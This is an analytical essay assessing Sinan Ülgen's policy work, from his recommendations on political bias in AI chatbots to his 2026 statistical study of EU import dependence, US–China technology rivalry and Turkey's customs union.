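He also recommends that governments work with industry to run a public AI literacy programme. There is some evidence that short warnings work. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports a protective effect, and *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) finds that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade makes it less persuasive. The second result applies more to propaganda than to Ülgen's main concern, because when a model's slant is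 accidental, there is no persuasive intent to disclose. General caution also doesn't help people spot particular errors. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, inaccurate claims barely increased participants' suspicion that their conversation partner was making things up.

His proposal for tools that show several models' answers together is the most original of the group. In the podcast with Momtaz and colleagues, he suggested a simpler version: ask two models and compare. He pointed out that a search engine returns a list of links, while a chatbot gives one answer and hides the disagreement. Comparison would have helped a user asking about chip exports. It would be less useful against a bias that models share, such as the one in PowerBench, and it can't show which answer is right.

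Ülgen recommends that governments using AI in policymaking test it for fairness, including with counterfactual tests, in which an evaluator changes one detail and checks whether the answer changes. For example, an evaluator might describe the same border incident twice, swapping the two countries. The two larger 2026 studies of bias used essentially this method. Counterfactual testing is probably his most useful recommendation, because it can reveal a double standard without requiring agreement on the correct view of the dispute.

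That matters because he never explains what an unbiased answer would look like. He praises ChatGPT for its balance, but a midpoint between Washington and Beijing isn't necessarily neutral. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* calls for research into ways to approximate neutrality, which is more realistic than removing bias altogether.

Finally, Ülgen thinks AI companies should be responsible for teaching users about the drawbacks of their models. He could also have asked companies to make the models more accurate and test them before release. If users struggle to recognize false claims, warning them is a poor substitute for these measures.

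### Polarization and regulation

Ülgen took the argument to a wider audience in *Biased AI Models Are Increasing Political Polarization* (2025), a May article in *Foreign Policy*. He compares AI with the printing press, which helped spread Calvinism and deepened the religious divisions behind the Thirty Years' War, and with social media, which people welcomed as a democratic force before others used it as a weapon. He argues that models are becoming a common source of information and that their ideological filters are a problem for public policy, especially when users don't know about them.

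The comparison with social media is a fair reason to study the effects early, but it isn't evidence of what those effects are. The January test doesn't support the headline's claim that AI has increased polarization. To show that, researchers would have to follow people's opinions over time and compare users of different models.

In the podcast, Ülgen explained the transatlantic dispute but said little about how governments should regulate AI. He told Momtaz and colleagues that EU technology laws pursue several public goals at once, which raises costs for companies, most of them American. He added that the EU worries more than the US about markets that tend towards monopoly. He linked Europe's wish for its own AI to revenue and to hard power, since states can use the technology as a weapon.

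His fellow podcast guest, Sam Winter-Levy, was the one who discussed AI-designed bioweapons, cyberattacks and American controls on chip exports. Ülgen does not propose an AI treaty, international safety standards for the most capable models or limits on military AI in either the paper or the podcast. In 2016 he wanted governments to negotiate rules on cyberweapons and surveillance exports, but his recommendations on AI are mostly about helping people understand and test the models they use.

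## What should Europe and Turkey do amid US–China technology rivalry, according to Ülgen?

Ülgen wants the EU to cut its dependence on a small number of critical imports and keep trading normally in everything else. He thinks complete self-sufficiency is unrealistic, and he doesn't want Europe to follow Washington's line or break with China. He also wants the EU to update its customs union with Turkey. He came to this position between 2022 and 2026, often writing with others. He argues for it in most detail in a statistical study of EU imports published in June 2026.

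### From shared rules to economic security

In 2022, Ülgen's main concern was still rules that could work for everyone. In *Rewiring Globalization*, a volume of regional studies, Ülgen (2022) sorted policy subjects by how closely governments agreed on them. He found more agreement on international tax than on data and technology, where agreement was limited because the EU put privacy first, the United States put the market first and China put state control first. He worried most about countries outside these three powers, which might pay rent indefinitely for technology that others own. He proposed a high-level commission on globalization, development and equity, a modest remedy given that, by his own account, governments disagreed about who should own knowledge in the first place.

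He did see two Western successes. Dozens of countries had modelled their privacy laws on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and many had copied European and American competition cases against large technology companies. However, the opening chapter, which European Sources Online credits to Ülgen and Ceylan Inan, attributes the GDPR's spread to the EU's practice of writing its privacy principles into trade agreements and funding conditions. Countries that want access to the EU market therefore adopt rules they had no part in drafting.

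By November 2024 Ülgen had turned to Europe's own security. He and Eugenia Baroncelli, a political scientist at the University of Bologna, wrote a chapter for the volume on economic statecraft that he edited with Rosa Balfour, director of Carnegie Europe. In *EU Open Strategic Autonomy and the Future of the Global Economic Order*, Baroncelli and Ülgen (2024) examined nine EU measures, including subsidies for chip factories, export controls and the screening of foreign investment. They asked whether each one made the EU more independent of the United States and whether it complied with WTO rules.

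They set out three possible futures. The EU could remain a passive follower of the United States, it could become independent enough to act as a third pole between Washington and Beijing, or its new measures could divide its members and push them towards national solutions. They thought the most likely outcome was growing independence with occasional friction.

Their evidence on technology is less encouraging than that forecast. The European Chips Act aims to double the EU's share of the world semiconductor market to 20 percent by 2030. The EU pledged to mobilize €43 billion, but Baroncelli and Ülgen cite a Brookings estimate that the goal requires about $164 billion of investment. They conclude that the act won't change Europe's position as a follower. The EU has also stayed close to American policy on export controls. Baroncelli and Ülgen are inconsistent about the Foreign Subsidies Regulation,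 which lets Brussels investigate companies that receive money from foreign governments. They first say it increases European autonomy, but later list it among measures that will bring "greater loyalty to the United States".

Both authors accept that most of the trade and investment measures conflict at least partly with WTO rules. They would change the rules, for example by protecting subsidies that serve a shared aim such as cutting emissions. In *Europe’s Fledgling Economic Statecraft and the Trump Challenge*, a commentary published the same month, Balfour and Ülgen (2024) warned that developing countries hear "digital divide" when European officials talk about technological sovereignty.

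In *Devising economic statecraft*, Ülgen (2025) explained why the EU's older approach of setting rules for others no longer worked. It depended on governments keeping economic policy separate from national security, and he thought that separation was ending. In 2016 he had expected Washington and Brussels to write the rules together, but he now called the incoming American president the clearest sign that the rules were breaking down.

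### Who says that national interests stand in the way?

In the June 2025 interview *Can the EU Achieve Its Tech Ambitions?* (Csernatoni and Ülgen, 2025), Ülgen asks the questions and Raluca Csernatoni, a Carnegie fellow who works on defence and emerging technology, gives all the answers. It is therefore a better source for her views than for his. Csernatoni predicts that the drive for technological sovereignty will collide with national interests. Ülgen evidently expected some tension between Brussels and the member states, since he asked her what tension she foresaw.

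Ülgen gives his own position in chapters he wrote with others. In the closing chapter of the 2024 volume, Balfour and Ülgen say that governments disagree about how ambitious EU industrial policy should be and how to pay for it. Small countries fear that a policy built on scale will favour large ones. Nationalist parties may want to protect industry but refuse to give Brussels the power to do it, which could leave member states competing in pursuit of their "perceived national interests". Baroncelli and Ülgen describe how this could happen with green technology. When the EU sets a target without providing much money, Germany can subsidize its own factories but poorer members can't. They consider outright fragmentation possible but unlikely.

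In these chapters, the obstacle is mostly money and who gets it. Csernatoni adds that security also divides member states. Some eastern and Baltic members prefer to stay close to American standards because they depend on the United States for defence, while other governments would accept more distance from Washington. She also points out that member states differ widely in their enthusiasm and capacity for enforcing EU digital laws. Her explanation is more complete, because extra funding from Brussels wouldn't settle a disagreement about how far to trust Washington.

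### How the 2026 study measures dependence

In *From Trade Dependence to Geopolitical Leverage*, Ülgen uses customs data on more than 5,000 products to compare 2019 with 2024. He scores each product from 0 to 1 on two indices. The Import Vulnerability Index (IVI) measures how exposed the EU is to a supply disruption, and the Substitution Difficulty Index (SDI) measures how hard it would be to replace the product or its supplier.

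| Index | Component | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| IVI | Concentration of suppliers | A few countries provide most imports |
| IVI | Largest supplier's share | One country dominates |
| IVI | Number of suppliers | Few countries sell the product to the EU |
| IVI | Volatility of imports | Volumes swing from year to year |
| IVI | Average distance | Goods travel further |
| IVI | Non-EU share | Less of the supply comes from other EU members |
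| SDI | Domestic capacity | The EU is a weak exporter of the product |
| SDI | Rarity | Few countries specialize in exporting it |
| SDI | Unused suppliers | Few other exporters are available |
| SDI | Variation in price | Prices differ widely, a sign that versions of the product aren't interchangeable |
| SDI | Balance of supplier shares | Supply is unevenly spread |

The first component is the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, the standard measure of concentration. It is the sum of the suppliers' squared shares, which are squared to give the largest supplier more weight. If three countries supply 60, 30 and 10 percent of a product, the index is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. If they supplied a third each, it would be 0.33, and with a single supplier it would be 1.

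Ülgen then rescales each component so that the product with the lowest value gets 0 and the one with the highest gets 1. If the least concentrated product in the data had an index of 0.06 and the most concentrated had 1, the 0.46 would become (0.46 − 0.06) ÷ (1 − 0.06), or about 0.43. Finally, he averages the components of each index with equal weights.

The IVI gives its six components equal weight, but three of them describe the same list of suppliers. In the invented example, the concentration index, the largest share (0.60) and the inverse of the number of suppliers (0.33) all come from the same three figures. Concentration therefore makes up half of the IVI, and it also affects the SDI through the balance of supplier shares. A product with one dominant supplier tends to score high on both indices, so they are less independent than plotting them on separate axes suggests. Ülgen says he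 checked the indices with principal component analysis, a statistical technique, but he doesn't report the results.

### What the grid shows about technology

Ülgen plots the two scores against each other and divides the graph into four parts, each with its own policy. Products that are neither vulnerable nor hard to replace need little attention. For vulnerable products with plenty of alternatives, the EU should gradually buy from more countries. For products that are hard to replace but not vulnerable, it should sign long-term agreements and hold modest stocks. Products that are both vulnerable and hard to replace need factories at home, joint production with allies and long-term purchase commitments to new suppliers.

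This last group, highly vulnerable imports that are hard to replace, grew from 6.8 percent of EU imports in 2019 to 7.5 percent in 2024, partly because Europe bought more lithium-ion batteries. Over the same period, the share of all highly vulnerable imports, including those that are easy to replace, fell from 11.3 to 10.6 percent.

Ülgen calls products that entered the most critical group after 2019 "high-risk". They made up 4.62 percent of imports in 2024, which on his figures was more than half of the critical group by value. The pandemic and the growth of electric cars could explain much of this shift, but some products may have been so close to a dividing line that a small change moved them across it. He doesn't explain how he chose the lines or test how moving them would affect the results.

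China's position in electronics is clearer. Ülgen's percentages count trade between EU members as imports, so China's share looks smaller than it would in the usual figures for trade with non-EU countries. The last column below excludes trade within the EU.

| Product, 2024 | From China | From other EU members | China's share of supply from outside the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar cells | 63.7% | 27.7% | 88% |
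| Computers | 54.5% | 35.0% | 84% |
| Lithium-ion batteries | 52.8% | 38.8% | 86% |
| Smartphones | 40.7% | 32.4% | 60% |

Ülgen acknowledges that some of the goods traded within Europe arrive from China and then cross another European border, and that Chinese-affiliated firms make others inside the EU. A Chinese computer that lands in Rotterdam and goes on to Munich can therefore appear as European supply. He says a study of where the value is added would better show how far the EU can replace Chinese suppliers. Without one, his finding that it has some capacity to do so is very uncertain.

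Ülgen is sceptical about Europe's position in batteries because European factories still depend on Chinese patents, components and finished cells. The position is weaker than his own example suggests, since Northvolt, the Swedish company he names as a domestic champion, had filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, more than a year before he published.

### Emerging risks

Ülgen's most original claim is that the greatest danger comes from goods whose supply still looks secure. "Emerging-risk" imports are those that were easy to replace in 2019 but hard to replace by 2024, although their supply remained stable. Of 5,238 products, he finds 267 that fit this description, and together they are worth about $341 billion, or 12.2 percent of imports. Electronics make up a quarter of the total, and the largest items include network equipment, electric motors and data-processing machines. He argues that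 governments are already working on the known problems, while these dependencies build up unnoticed.

This list is useful for officials who want to act early, when finding another supplier is still cheap. But he doesn't test his prediction that emerging risks are worse than existing ones. He could have counted how many of the products that were stable but hard to replace in 2019 had become vulnerable by 2024. If few had, the EU would do better to concentrate on batteries and solar cells, where it has a problem now.

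### Which suppliers might use their position?

Ülgen judges which countries could do harm by whether they have both the capability and the intent, a test borrowed from security studies. He bases capability on forward linkages, meaning how much other production depends on an input. Crude oil and unprocessed metals get 5 out of 5, electronic components and semiconductors get 4, medicines and vehicles get 2, and clothing gets 1. He combines these scores with the number and value of each country's exports to rank the suppliers, with the United States, China and the United Kingdom at the top.

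Countries seem to rank higher if they sell many different products. The United Kingdom sells the EU 1,870 kinds of hard-to-replace product, the United States 1,855 and China 1,854, so the three look almost equal. By value, however, China provides 25 percent of the supplies of these products from outside the EU, while the United States provides 9.6 percent. Ülgen reports that the top five countries account for 16 percent of critical supplies, which can't be a share of value if China alone has 25 percent. It is probably a share of his importance score, which would mean the score greatly understates China's weight.

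He measures intent by comparing how countries voted in the UN General Assembly from 2020 to 2025. Where EU members voted differently from one another, he simulates a common European vote from their individual votes. Eighteen important suppliers vote much as the EU does, and he calls them the strategic core. Ten other important suppliers, including China, India and Brazil, vote differently, and he calls them the zone of dependence. These ten provide 37 percent of hard-to-replace imports. The remaining 116 countries matter less to European supply chains.

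UN votes are easy to compare across countries, but they don't reliably show which countries will cut off supplies. The zone of dependence includes Morocco and Tunisia but not Russia, which reduced gas deliveries to Europe after invading Ukraine. Russia was presumably too small a supplier by 2024 to qualify. Taiwan, the leading producer of advanced chips, isn't a UN member, so it has no voting record.

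The United States is the hardest country to classify. Ülgen's index places it in the strategic core, but in his conclusions he calls it one of the largest multipliers of risk to European supply chains. His judgement is better than the index here, because the index averages over six years and so gives little weight to recent changes, such as the American vote in February 2025 against a European-backed resolution on Ukraine.

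### The missing services

Ülgen concludes that the EU is in a double bind, dependent on the United States for energy and on China for technology. This conclusion depends heavily on his use of statistics on trade in goods, which leave out American cloud services and AI models. He concedes in a note that a full measure would include control over infrastructure and intellectual property. Including these would almost certainly show that the EU also depends heavily on the United States for technology.

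Ülgen recounts that a 2021 European Commission study identified 137 products on which the EU was highly dependent. They made up about 6 percent of the value of imports from outside the bloc, and China supplied about half of that value. His own figure of 7.5 percent is similar, which makes it more believable. But the Commission's 2022 follow-up had already gone further than his study by also looking at cybersecurity and software.

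Ülgen recommends what he calls selective de-risking. He says the EU should identify the inputs whose loss would disrupt the wider economy and protect them with stockpiles, industrial support, new suppliers and diplomacy. This follows well from his finding that 81 percent of imports are low risk. But he gives no costs and treats the EU as a single importer, so officials couldn't use the study to decide which countries should hold the stocks or pay for them. In chapters he co-authored, he expected the trouble to start with those decisions.

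### Turkey's place

Turkey comes sixth in Ülgen's ranking of suppliers and sixteenth in closeness to the EU at the UN, which puts it in the strategic core. He therefore criticizes the EU for making no progress on modernizing its customs union with Turkey, even though it concluded a free-trade agreement with India in January 2026.

The complaint is fair, but the ranking supports it less than he suggests. Turkey sells the EU about 1,700 kinds of hard-to-replace product, and that breadth probably explains much of its sixth place. He doesn't name any Turkish input that European manufacturers would struggle to buy elsewhere. The voting score also places Turkey just ahead of Canada, which makes the score hard to accept as a measure of political closeness to Europe.

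Ülgen doesn't say in the study whether a modernized customs union should include digital trade. If it did, the EU would probably ask Turkey to follow its privacy rules in return for access, as he and Inan described in 2022, and Turkey would again be adopting laws it had no vote on. In their July 2026 paper, Ülgen and Akkaya advise Turkey to protect the few things that matter most and stay open elsewhere, which is much the same as his advice to Brussels.

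### Does Europe have leverage of its own?

While Ülgen measures what other countries could do to Europe, the Jacques Delors Institute's *Relearning the Language of Power* (2026) measures what Europe could do to them. It identifies 41 products for which China gets more than 80 percent of its imports from the EU, and 67 such products for the United States. They include insulin, ingredients for medicines and specialized industrial machines. According to the institute, reducing dependence protects Europe's freedom to act but gives it no power over others. The institute wants the EU to be ready to use these products as a deterrent, and to combine its leverage with that of other middle powers.

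This fills a gap in Ülgen's study, where he advises the EU to use its "upstream technological advantages" but never lists them. But the disagreement is smaller than it looks. In 2024 Baroncelli and Ülgen supported the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, which allows trade restrictions against a country that uses economic pressure, and agreed with its supporters that it works best as a threat. Bruegel also recommends both reducing dependence on China and the United States in the medium term and having a way to answer threats in the meantime.

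Making the threat credible is harder. A high import share doesn't prove that a buyer has no alternative, and European governments would find it very difficult to withhold insulin from patients. *Relearning the language of power*, the Elcano Royal Institute's summary of the same research, includes a stronger example, the extreme ultraviolet machines that chipmakers need for the most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them. But they contain American parts, and the EU couldn't use them against the US or China without the consent of the Dutch government, which decides on the export licences.
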